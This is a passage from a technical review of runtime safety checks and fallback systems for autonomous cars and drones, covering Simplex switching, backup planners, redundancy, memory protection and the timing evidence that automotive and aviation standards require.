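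An independent check of the trajectory remains important because Alpamayo 2 Edge still makes serious errors. In 875 simulated test scenarios, each run three times, it drove an average of 15 kilometres between events in which it caused an accident or left the road, though the scenarios may be harder than everyday driving. A time safeguard like the Munich supervisor's can reject a trajectory delayed by a long explanation.

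## What takes over when a check fails, and what does the spare equipment cost?

When a check rejects the main system's command, the vehicle immediately needs something else to follow. This can come from a simpler controller, a backup planner, a second computer, or an emergency path stored in the previous control cycle. Any of these backups helps only if it takes over while the vehicle can still avoid the danger. Each also adds weight or uses computing time, memory or power, and a small drone has little room for any of these.

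### Switching while there is still time

The Simplex architecture, described in a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, has an unverified controller, a simpler verified controller and a decision module. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as a combination of two algorithms that keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Like the enforcer at a virtual fence, the decision module has to act while the vehicle can still stop in time. It must switch to the verified controller before the vehicle leaves what *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls recoverable states, those from which that controller can keep the vehicle within its safety limits from then on.

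In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) worked out how early a drone patrolling a city must switch from its unverified controller to a backup. Their decision module runs every Δ seconds and switches if any sequence of commands from the unverified controller could take the drone out of the recoverable states within 2Δ.

The factor of two comes from the worst case. After a check passes, the next comes one period, Δ, later. If it fails, the verified controller, which also runs once per period, may need up to another Δ to send its first command. The unverified controller can therefore stay in control for up to 2Δ after a successful check.

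For a drone flying straight at a virtual fence, the module must switch unless

d ≥ vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / (2b), with τ = 2Δ

where d is the distance to the fence, v is the speed, a is the hardest acceleration the unverified controller could command, and b is the verified controller's braking. This is the RSS distance to a stationary vehicle, with 2Δ as the response time. The table uses a speed of 5 m/s and 6 m/s² for both a and b.

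| Time between checks | Distance at which the module must switch |
|---|---|
| Continuous checking | 2.1 m |
| 20 ms | 2.5 m |
| 50 ms | 3.1 m |
| 100 ms | 4.3 m |
| 150 ms | 5.6 m |

A slow handover has the same effect as slow checking. If the switch itself takes another 50 milliseconds, the 3.1 metres become 3.7.

Switching earlier causes needless interventions. Suppose the main system works correctly and plans to start braking 3 metres from the fence. The module never interferes if the check runs every 20 milliseconds, but with 50 milliseconds between checks it takes over at 3.1 metres, just before the main system would have braked.

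In Desai and colleagues' tests, a drone using only the unverified controller took 10 seconds on average to fly between four points, but it sometimes hit obstacles. It took 14 seconds with Simplex and 24 with only the verified controller.

They also simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres. The unverified controllers were in control more than 96% of the time, and the verified ones prevented 109 potential failures. There were still 34 crashes, about one every three hours. In each crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the verified controller did not run in time.

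The researchers' safety proof assumes that each program runs on schedule, but the simulation used ordinary operating-system timers, so the crashes do not contradict the proof. Desai and colleagues believed that a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes but had not yet tried one. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) likewise states that Simplex guarantees safety only if the verified controller and the decision module run in every control cycle.

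### A fast check can still switch too late

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes a Simplex system for a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Before the robot drives, a laptop computes the set of positions and headings from which each verified controller can bring it back, which takes about 100 minutes per controller. During driving, the onboard decision module predicts the state that the current command will lead to and looks up whether it is in the stored set.

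The lookup took 0.028 milliseconds on average over 81,749 cycles and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Both times fit easily into the robot's 50-millisecond control cycle, but the robot carries a PC processor. The researchers have not explained why the slowest lookup took almost 150 times the average.

Choosing how far ahead to predict was harder. In a simulation that used the same equations as the stored sets, predicting one cycle ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The researchers then repeated the test on the real robot with deliberate faults in the main controller.

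| Prediction | Largest distance from the path on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 1 cycle (50 ms) | 11.4 m |
| 5 cycles (250 ms) | 2.3 m |
| 10 cycles (500 ms) | 1.1 m |
| 15 cycles (750 ms) | 0.7 m |

The equations leave out wheel slip and motor delay, so the real robot responded later than predicted. Looking further ahead compensates for this but makes the module switch earlier than it would need to with an accurate model. The researchers found the 15 cycles by trial, so the original proof does not cover them. With 12 cycles and a neural network as the main controller, the robot completed three runs on an urban track with about one short intervention per run, and never strayed more than 0.41 metres.

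### The Munich backup planner

A car in traffic usually needs a planned path as its fallback, because braking straight ahead may not be enough. In January 2026, Moller and colleagues presented a first version of the backup planner that their supervisor still lacks. It runs on one 800 MHz Cortex-R52 core, the same type that runs the supervisor, and works in four steps:

1. It chooses a set of end states that differ in duration, final speed and sideways distance from the route.
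2. It connects the car's current state to each end state with a smooth curve, using one polynomial for the movement along the route and another for the movement across it.
3. It discards curves that the car cannot drive, for example because they need a tighter turn than the steering allows.
4. It scores the remaining curves by their distance from the route, their speed and their acceleration, and selects the best.

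The researchers tested it in a simulated left turn without any obstacles. Times are in milliseconds.

| Candidate paths | Shortest | Average | Longest | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 287.4 | 287.7 | 287.8 | 0.14% |
| 32 | 570.4 | 570.5 | 570.7 | 0.05% |
| 64 | 1,137.4 | 1,138.0 | 1,139.0 | 0.14% |
| 100 | 1,774.5 | 1,775.2 | 1,777.5 | 0.17% |

Jitter in this table is the longest time minus the shortest, which is stricter than the researchers' definition, the deviation from the average. A desktop computer was faster on average, but its times varied widely once other driving software ran beside the planner.

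Each candidate path of 30 points takes about 17.8 milliseconds, or 14 million clock cycles. The supervisor checks a finished trajectory on the same type of core in 1.1 milliseconds, so better software could probably make the planner much faster. Moller and colleagues see the most room for improvement in evaluating the candidates, which takes most of the time. They also suggest concentrating the candidates where they are likely to be useful instead of spreading them evenly.

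The paper concludes that the planner is too slow to drive the car normally, but that its predictable timing makes it suitable as a backup. The timing results are convincing, although they are measurements and not a proven limit. It is less certain that the resulting paths would be good enough.

One problem is that the paths can be out of date. The planner would run in the background so that a path is always ready. If planning takes time T, each path is based on data that are already T old when it is finished, and it has to serve for another T until the next one arrives, so the data can be up to 2T old. With 16 candidates, that is 0.58 seconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 8 metres. With 100 candidates, it is 3.55 seconds, and since each path covers only three seconds, it may run out before its replacement is ready.

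Three seconds is also too short to stop from high speed. To stop from 100 km/h in that time, a car would have to brake at 9.3 m/s², which is more than many road surfaces allow. On a motorway, the car would usually still be moving at the end of the path.

Checking for obstacles need not take long. With upright boxes, checking 16 candidates at 30 points each against 20 objects takes about 38,000 comparisons, or 0.2 milliseconds at four clock cycles per comparison. More exact shapes would take longer, and the running time would then depend on the traffic. Obstacles may also block all 16 candidates, so the planner might need the larger sets that it is too slow to evaluate.

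The planner also depends on the main computer for the car's position, the route and the list of objects. It could take over if the main planner hangs while perception keeps working, but if the whole main computer fails, it receives no new data and can supply only its last path. In its present form, it is a plausible backup for the main planner at city speeds if tests with obstacles confirm the timing.

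### A second full computer

Waymo compares the two halves of its computer to independent engines. In normal driving they work as one unit and run full workloads in parallel. If one develops a fault, the other takes over. Because that half is a full computer, it can still perceive and plan, so the car can avoid new obstacles and look for a safe place to stop. Waymo does not disclose how long the takeover takes or whether the remaining half has to drop any functions.

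A second computer protects mainly against hardware faults, since two copies of the same software can make the same mistake. For this reason, Yu and colleagues gave PerceptIn's shuttle a separate braking system that uses radar and sonar.

A spare can run below full speed, or stay switched off, until it is needed. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) distinguishes cold standby, in which the spare is off, from hot standby, in which it runs normally. Warm standby is in between, with the spare running at a lower rate. A spare planner that runs twice a second instead of ten times needs about a fifth of the computing time, but its latest plan may be up to half a second old when it takes over.

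The part that decides which computer is in charge also needs verification. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that handover and voting between redundant systems add their own failure modes, which research on safety algorithms rarely covers.

### The path from the previous cycle

The cheapest fallback is a path that has already passed its check, like the emergency path the BMW kept from the previous cycle. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses the same method in a planner for streets with blocked views. The car always has a safe fallback if its first path is safe and the reachable sets include every movement other road users could make.

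Such a path needs only 600 bytes of memory if it has 30 points, with five four-byte numbers for each. The car can switch to it at once because it has already been calculated. The main burden is planning a new escape path in every cycle, which took 16 milliseconds on average in the BMW tests.

The path survives a crash of the main computer only if it is in the memory of another processor that can steer and brake. That processor also needs to know the car's position, or the car will gradually drift off the path.

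A car can sometimes respond to a failed check with a milder correction than a full emergency stop. The planner in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* gradually shifts the intended acceleration towards the emergency path's until the plan passes. If the original plan was to accelerate at 1 m/s² and the emergency path brakes at 4 m/s², braking at 1.5 m/s² may be enough.

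*Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists three further options for a planner that runs out of time: the latest safe path from the unfinished calculation, the remaining part of the previous solution, or a path that stops the car within the permitted area. The late result may still arrive. De Niza and colleagues point out that it uses old sensor data, so the system needs a rule for deciding whether to discard it.

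Some systems keep no checked path in reserve. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the car brakes if no path passes the check, but the braking has not passed it either.

| Fallback | If the main planner hangs | If the main computer fails | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich planner, 16 candidates | New paths, from data up to 0.58 s old | Only its last path | Safety processor |
| Second full computer | Normal driving, unless the same error affects both | Normal or reduced driving | A full computer |
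| Path from the previous cycle | One checked path to a standstill | The same path, if another processor stores and follows it | None, or a small processor |

The methods complement each other because the car can start following the stored path immediately, which gives a slower backup planner or second computer time to find a better option than stopping in the lane.

### Cars can stop, but drones have to land

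A car's emergency path normally ends at zero speed, as *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* requires. A stationary car needs no further control, but it may not be safe where it stands. The *Contingency Planning* review notes that the emergency manoeuvre may cause a collision if other road users break the rules.

Braking may also fail. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulated a car at 10 m/s that suddenly reaches a patch of black ice. On the ice, it can brake at only about 2.5 m/s², so it needs 20 metres to stop, compared with about 6 on a dry road. A backup-based filter with braking as its only fallback failed in 62% of runs. A version that could also change lanes to the left or right did not fail in any run, because it chose the manoeuvre that suited the traffic.

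A hovering drone continues to use power, so hovering only postpones the problem. Desai and colleagues therefore added a second decision module for the battery. It makes the drone land if

b − c < L

where b is the remaining charge, c is the most the drone could use in the next two check periods, and L is the charge it needs to land from its greatest height. Suppose a drone can fly for 440 seconds, uses power evenly and takes 20 seconds to land, so L is 4.5%. With a check every 5 seconds, c is 2.3% and the drone lands at 6.8%. With a check every 30 seconds, it has to land at 18.2%. Slow checking again leads to early intervention, though batteries drain slowly enough for this monitor to run far less often than one for obstacles.

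Aeroplanes cannot hover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

Cars and drones differ most when all control stops. A car on a straight road may keep rolling in its lane for the 288 milliseconds that the Munich planner needs. A drone whose rotors stop falls 0.4 metres in that time, and 15 metres in the 1.8 seconds that 100 candidates take. A small drone's fallback therefore has to be ready on the processor that already controls the motors. If that processor fails, usually nothing else can take over.

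### Protecting processors and memory

A fallback is useful only if its processor works correctly. Radiation or electrical noise can flip a bit in a processor or its memory, which changes a number or an instruction without damaging the chip.

Lockstep, which NVIDIA's Orin uses in its safety island, runs the same program on a pair of cores and compares their outputs, so it needs twice as many cores. If the outputs differ, the hardware reports an error within a few clock cycles. The comparison doesn't identify which core is wrong, so the pair normally has to restart or hand over control. With three cores, the two that agree can continue, but three cores are then doing the work of one. Lockstep does not detect programming errors, because they affect all the cores in the same way.

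Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each piece of data. In a simple version, seven bits have positions 1 to 7. Four hold data, and the bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 are check bits. The memory sets them so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

- group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

If bit 6 flips, groups 2 and 4 each have an odd number of 1s. Adding the two group numbers gives 6, the position of the error, and the memory flips that bit back. One more check bit for the whole word lets the memory detect two flipped bits but not correct them.

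Longer words need relatively fewer check bits.

| Data bits | Check bits | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 63% |
| 32 | 7 | 22% |
| 64 | 8 | 12.5% |

For a flight controller with 192 kilobytes of memory and 32-bit words, the check bits would take another 42 kilobytes.

### Protecting the important parts of a neural network

The effect of a bit flip in a neural network varies greatly. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, one flipped bit can turn it into 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would ruin the output. In an eight-bit whole number, flipping the highest bit turns 5 into −123, while flipping the lowest turns it into 4. Quantising weights to eight-bit whole numbers therefore limits the damage from a single flip as well as saving memory.

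Engineers can reduce the overhead by protecting only the parts of the network where errors matter most. They find these parts by deliberately flipping bits in tests and recording which flips change the network's decision. The table gives the calculated overhead for the 304-kilobyte network that locates a person from a nano-drone.

| Protection | Extra memory | Extra computation | Remaining weakness |
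|---|---|---|---|
| Check bits for all weights | 38 kB | Little, if the memory hardware does it | Several flips in one word |
| Check bits for the two highest bits of each weight | 9.5 kB | Depends on the hardware | Other flips change a weight by up to 32 steps out of 255 |
| Upper and lower limits on each layer's outputs | Under 1 kB | About 1% or less | Wrong values within the limits |
| Run the most sensitive tenth twice | Space for a second result | 10% | Errors elsewhere, and flipped weights |
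| Run the whole network twice | Space for a second result | 100% | Flipped weights |

Running the network twice detects only temporary errors during the calculation. It misses a flipped bit in a weight, because both runs use the same weight and produce the same wrong answer. Checking outputs against limits adds little computation, because each output takes dozens or hundreds of multiplications to compute but only two comparisons to check.

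Selective protection works only if the tests have found the sensitive parts. It suits the main system because a separate check may still catch that system's errors. The fallback and the decision module are small enough to protect completely.

### Energy and weight

Yu and colleagues calculated what a second server would cost PerceptIn's 2020 shuttle, which had a 6-kilowatt-hour battery. The vehicle itself drew 600 watts and its driving system 175, so it ran for

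6,000 / (600 + 175) = 7.7 hours

on one charge, compared with 10 hours without the driving system. An idle second server would draw another 31 watts and shorten this by 0.3 hours, or 3% of the shuttle's ten-hour working day. The radar and sonar units together draw only 15 watts.

At full load, the second server would draw 149 watts and cut the shuttle's running time by about 1.2 hours, to 6.5 hours. The paper's figure of a 3.5-hour loss is relative to a shuttle with no driving system.

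The share is smaller in a full-sized car. Suppose an electric robotaxi draws 4.5 kilowatts on average in city traffic and its main computer draws 350 watts. A second computer at full load would reduce the car's range by about 7%, while a 5-watt safety processor would reduce it by 0.1%.

On a nano-drone, weight matters more than electricity. Zango and Lan report that a 4.4-gram board with a GAP8 chip cuts the Crazyflie's flight time by about 22%, from 440 to 340 seconds, although it raises electrical power use by only about 1.5%. Basic rotor physics explains most of the loss, because the power a drone needs to hover grows with its weight to the power of 1.5:

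(31.4 / 27)^1.5 × 1.015 = 1.27

With 27% more power, the battery lasts about 346 seconds, close to the reported figure. By the same formula, one extra gram shortens the flight by about 23 seconds, and a second GAP8 board, carried as a spare, would reduce it to about 280 seconds. A verified controller running on the existing flight controller adds no weight, so it is the most practical fallback for a drone this size, even though it shares a processor with the software it may have to replace.

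## What must be shown about timing and memory before approval?

Hardly any rules set a fixed limit on the time or memory a safety layer may use. Under the car standards, the manufacturer must work out how quickly a fault becomes dangerous and show that the vehicle responds sooner. Aviation guidance calls for evidence of worst-case execution time and memory use. Most small drones need neither kind of evidence, because authorities limit where they fly instead of examining their software.

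| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in car electronics and software | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 21448 | Cars that behave dangerously without a fault | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in cars | Voluntary specification |
| UL 4600 | Safety arguments for self-driving vehicles | Voluntary standard |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | Binding in countries that apply it |
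| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving in general | Not yet in force |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Accepted method, not compulsory |
| AMC 20-193 and AC 20-193 | Multi-core processors in aircraft | Accepted method, not compulsory |
| ASTM F3269 | Run-time assurance in aircraft | Voluntary standard |
| European machine-learning guidance | Learned functions in aircraft | Guidance for future approvals |

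ISO 26262 can be hard to avoid, even though its foreword, in ISO's *Road vehicles*, refers to the "voluntary nature of standards". Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* that vehicle systems need functional safety to gain approval, and ISO 26262 is the industry's standard for it. The current edition dates from 2018, and the consultancy Omnex expects the next one in the second quarter of 2028 (*Automotive Standards Update*, 2026).

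### From a fault to a hazard

ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault in the vehicle's electronics to a possible hazardous event. The vehicle has to detect the fault and reach a safe state before the interval ends, as *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains:

T_detect + T_react < fault-tolerant time interval

Schmid and colleagues studied a BMW system with two channels, each able to drive the car. If one fails, software called the arbitration logic must activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds. This logic has to meet ASIL D, but the fallback needs only ASIL B because the car slows down after the switch, which limits the risk. Some other goals, such as keeping the car on its planned path in normal operation, allow no time to react to a failure, so the design has to prevent it.

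The table splits the 200 milliseconds for each of four faults. The detection times come from a robot with two redundant computers, described in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026). The 100-millisecond reaction time is an assumption.

| Fault | Detection | Reaction | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network chip hangs | 2 ms | 100 ms | 98 ms |
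| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 100 ms | 62 ms |
| Regular "still running" signal stops | 52 ms | 100 ms | 48 ms |
| Sensor fails | 2,010 ms | 100 ms | None, 1,910 ms too late |

The last two detection times are deliberately long so that brief disturbances do not trigger an alarm. The robot waits 50 milliseconds for a missing signal and two seconds for a faulty sensor. Two seconds may be acceptable for that robot, but a car with a 200-millisecond interval would need a much shorter wait and have to accept more false alarms. The robot's computers also take about 40 seconds to restart after a severe fault, and the robot has no spare during that time.

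The result depends heavily on when the hazard is considered to begin. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports that engineers currently decide this by subjective judgement. Suppose a steering fault pushes a 1.8-metre-wide car sideways at 3 m/s² from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. The car crosses the lane marking after 0.75 seconds and hits a car of the same width in the next lane after 1.06 seconds. Counting the hazard from the second moment instead of the first adds about 310 milliseconds, which is longer than the Munich backup planner takes for 16 candidate paths.

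According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), the standard also offers very little guidance on how to divide the interval, though it requires a suitable split.

### Low-grade software next to high-grade software

When programs with different safety grades run on the same car computer, ISO 26262 requires the manufacturer either to make all the software meet the highest grade present or to show that the lower-grade programs cannot disturb the higher-grade ones (AUTOSAR, 2020). The standard calls this freedom from interference. A large driving network is very unlikely to meet ASIL D, so if it shares a computer with an ASIL D checker, only the second option is realistic.

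The network's software could overwrite the checker's data in memory. AUTOSAR's operating system can place programs in separate memory areas and block each one from writing outside its own. This slows the system somewhat, and the slowdown grows with the number of switches between programs.

The checker can run late if other software keeps the processor busy or holds something the checker needs. AUTOSAR's operating system can enforce a minimum gap between a task's starts, in addition to the time budgets described earlier. Together, these limits keep each task within the values Cⱼ and Tⱼ used in the response-time formula. The operating system can also limit how long a task locks a shared resource or blocks interrupts, since the simple formula leaves out the waiting this causes.

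AUTOSAR also includes a watchdog manager. Its "deadline supervision" measures the time between two points in a program, but only when the program reaches the second point, so it raises no alarm if a checker hangs between them. A second function, "alive supervision", detects such hangs by counting how often the program reports in a given period. AUTOSAR warns that using its safety features does not by itself make a car compliant.

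Prototypes often lack these functions. *A Comparison of ROS 2 and AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform* (2026) tested both systems against requirements collected from the car industry, including monitoring of execution-time limits. AUTOSAR's newer Adaptive Platform supports this monitoring, while ROS 2 has no central fault manager or central way to trigger a safe state.

Giving programs separate memory areas does not guarantee that they won't affect each other's timing. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, calls software "silent" if it does not disturb other programs' memory, and "implicitly safe" if it also has assured timing properties, such as a known execution time. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) notes that programs on one chip must be independent in both memory and timing, which is difficult because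 they share caches and memory connections.

### Danger without a fault

A neural network that runs exactly as designed but fails to detect a cyclist has no fault as ISO 26262 defines the term. ISO 21448 covers such cases, where the function itself is inadequate. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor problems by their root cause. Crashed sensor software falls mainly under ISO 26262 and fog under ISO 21448, while a cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both.

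The same reasoning suggests that late results can fall under either standard. A planner that hangs because of a programming error has a fault, while perception software that slows at a crowded junction probably has an insufficiency. A manufacturer would then need evidence from crowded junctions as well as a timing monitor.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), it provides a framework for arguing convincingly that an AI-based system is safe. UL 4600 asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, for the whole self-driving vehicle. None of the three documents sets a running time for neural networks, so the manufacturer has to derive one from the situations the vehicle will meet and defend it. *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety*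 (2020), a notice from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, discussed UL 4600, functional safety and the subject of ISO 21448, but made none of them compulsory.

### Reaction and takeover in the UN rules

UN Regulation 157 has applied since 2021 to cars that keep their lane while the driver looks elsewhere. Its original text is unusual in containing a reaction time. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever

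time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed. Multiplying both sides by v gives the stopping condition from earlier, with braking at 6 m/s² and a total delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the rule applies if the other vehicle is more than 11.8 metres ahead as it enters the lane.

The Honda computer takes an average of 296 milliseconds to go from camera to trajectory, which would leave 54 milliseconds for everything else. The rule is somewhat more lenient than this suggests, because it applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

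The regulation also affects how long the fallback must be able to drive. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning a controlled stop, except in a severe failure, when it may begin at once. A stored path of three seconds is too short to cover that wait. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among the many that a UN meeting might amend in June 2026, so newer versions may contain different values.

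The UN forum for vehicle regulations approved a broader rule, draft Regulation 185, for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect only if no more than a fifth of them object within six months. The earliest it can enter into force is the end of January 2027.

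The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reports from the road than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A manufacturer will probably have to justify most of its own reaction times. It is unclear how strictly authorities will judge those times, because a document interpreting the rules was still being revised in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

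A parallel text covers countries with a different approval system, such as the United States. It takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the United States planned to publish the draft for comment and that China's national version is more detailed.

### Aircraft software

DO-178C grades aircraft software from level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for software with no effect on safety. For levels A to C, developers have to verify that the source code is correct and consistent, which includes checking its memory use and worst-case execution time, but the standard does not prescribe a method. It dates from 2011 and, as the vendor Green Hills Software notes, does not address programs on different cores that compete for memory.

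Two nearly identical documents fill this gap, EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) from the European aviation agency and FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) from its American counterpart. They apply if a chip has at least two active cores and runs software of level A, B or C. The applicant has to

- find every way in which programs on different cores could disturb each other, and verify the countermeasures
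- show that the programs' combined demand for memory and data connections never exceeds what the chip has, even in the worst case
- show that each program has enough time while all the others are running

The evidence should come from the real chip in its final configuration, because a simulation may not reproduce the manufacturer's undisclosed internal mechanisms. Applicants also have to identify energy-saving features that change the clock speed. For example, the Jetson Orin Nano dropped to about half its clock speed near its power limit. The guidance covers systems that move programs between cores during operation only if strict limits keep the behaviour predictable.

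Neither document is law. EASA states that compliance "is not mandatory", but any alternative must be equally safe and needs the agency's approval.

ASTM F3269, first published in 2017, applies the Simplex principle to aircraft. It sets strict requirements for the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, but allows the complex function to remain unverified.

Christensen and colleagues explain that, under EASA's machine-learning guidance, applicants must set numerical limits on how far a network's performance may differ on new data, and show that the network behaves stably in all the conditions it is meant for. Applicants are also asked to verify the network on the target hardware, in its quantised and compiled form. Developers have shown that ordinary aviation methods can cover some learned functions up to level C, such as one that recognises runway signs, but higher levels need new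 methods.

The amount of memory available can determine which of these demands an applicant faces. According to Christensen and colleagues, a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of working memory. The ACAS Xu table does not fit in that, so developers have to justify a compressed version.

### Why small drones escape these demands

European law divides drone flights into three categories. The "open" category covers flights by drones under 25 kilograms that stay within the pilot's sight and below 120 metres. These flights need no prior authorisation, and nobody examines the flight software's worst-case execution time. In the United States, drones under 25 kilograms can fly under standard rules without an airworthiness certificate.

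The reason is that light drones can do only limited harm. A 27-gram drone at 5 m/s has a kinetic energy of 0.34 joules, about as much as a tennis ball tossed at 12 km/h. A 25-kilogram drone at 19 m/s has about 13,000 times as much, so the rules for heavier drones rely more on keeping them away from people.

Riskier flights, such as those beyond the pilot's sight, fall into the "specific" category. The operator usually assesses them with SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment). It uses the drone's size and speed and the number of people below to estimate the risk to people on the ground, and the local air traffic to estimate the risk to other aircraft. It then assigns a level from I to VI, which sets how much evidence the authority wants. An operator can often lower the level by choosing an emptier route, which is much cheaper than analysing software. Only drones in the "certified" category,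 which includes those that carry passengers, are approved like ordinary aircraft.

SORA does have one requirement similar to those for aircraft. A drone flying next to a crowded area must reliably stay out of it. Version 2.0 required less than one escape in 10,000 flight hours, and recognised development standards for any software whose errors could directly cause an escape. A simple geofence device that can cut the motors is much easier to justify under these requirements than a complete autopilot.

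### Do the rules favour a separate chip?

No rule requires the checker to have a separate chip, but several make a checker with its own chip easier to approve. The multi-core guidance does not apply to a chip with a single active core. It also requires no analysis of interference between lockstep cores, or between cores that communicate only through conventional aircraft data buses. A single-core checker on such a bus therefore needs no interference analysis, but on a shared chip the analysis must include all the other software. Khelassi et al. (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, argue that existing methods cover only parts of that analysis.

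In cars, a safety island offers much of the same advantage inside one chip. Texas Instruments gives its island a separate voltage supply, clock and reset, so it can keep running if the rest of the chip hangs.

*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* notes that spreading a function over many components adds latency, and all of that latency counts towards the fault-tolerant time interval. One central computer responds faster but creates a single point of failure. *A Survey of Timing Variability in Microservice-Based Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) notes that reserving hardware for critical programs makes a system less flexible.

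On balance, the rules favour a small checker with its own processor, as long as the link to it is fast and has a known maximum delay. The advantage is greatest in aviation, where the exemptions are explicit. The rules create no such incentive for small drones in the open category.

### Must the learned system be on time too?

ASTM F3269 makes the checking layer responsible for timing, and *Maxwait* (2026) shows how that can work. In its programming model, a component waits up to a fixed time for an input and runs a fault routine if none arrives. A braking program that expects lidar data can therefore detect their absence within a known time, even if the whole network fails, provided its own computer still works. The lidar software needs no guaranteed running time. The braking program can discard late data if delays are rare, or switch off the driver-assistance function if they are frequent.

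The multi-core guidance is stricter and makes no exception for learned software, so a network of level A, B or C on a multi-core chip must have enough time to finish even when every other program is running. BMW's safety goals similarly require ASIL D for both the channel that normally drives the car and the logic that replaces it.

Part of the disagreement is about what the vehicle can do without its main system. If a fallback is always ready, a late result reduces comfort and availability, but not safety. If the main system is the only one that can land a drone or steer through a bend, meeting its deadline is a safety requirement.

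Late results must be rare even when the fallback is good. Suppose one plan in a million is late and each late plan triggers an emergency manoeuvre. A car that plans ten times a second would make one such manoeuvre about every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would make 360 a day. Each could surprise the driver behind. The most defensible demand is therefore a proven time limit for the checker and the fallback, and a measured, very low rate of late results from the learned system. A proven time limit for the network too would be safer still, but nobody has published one short enough to be useful for driving models that generate text.
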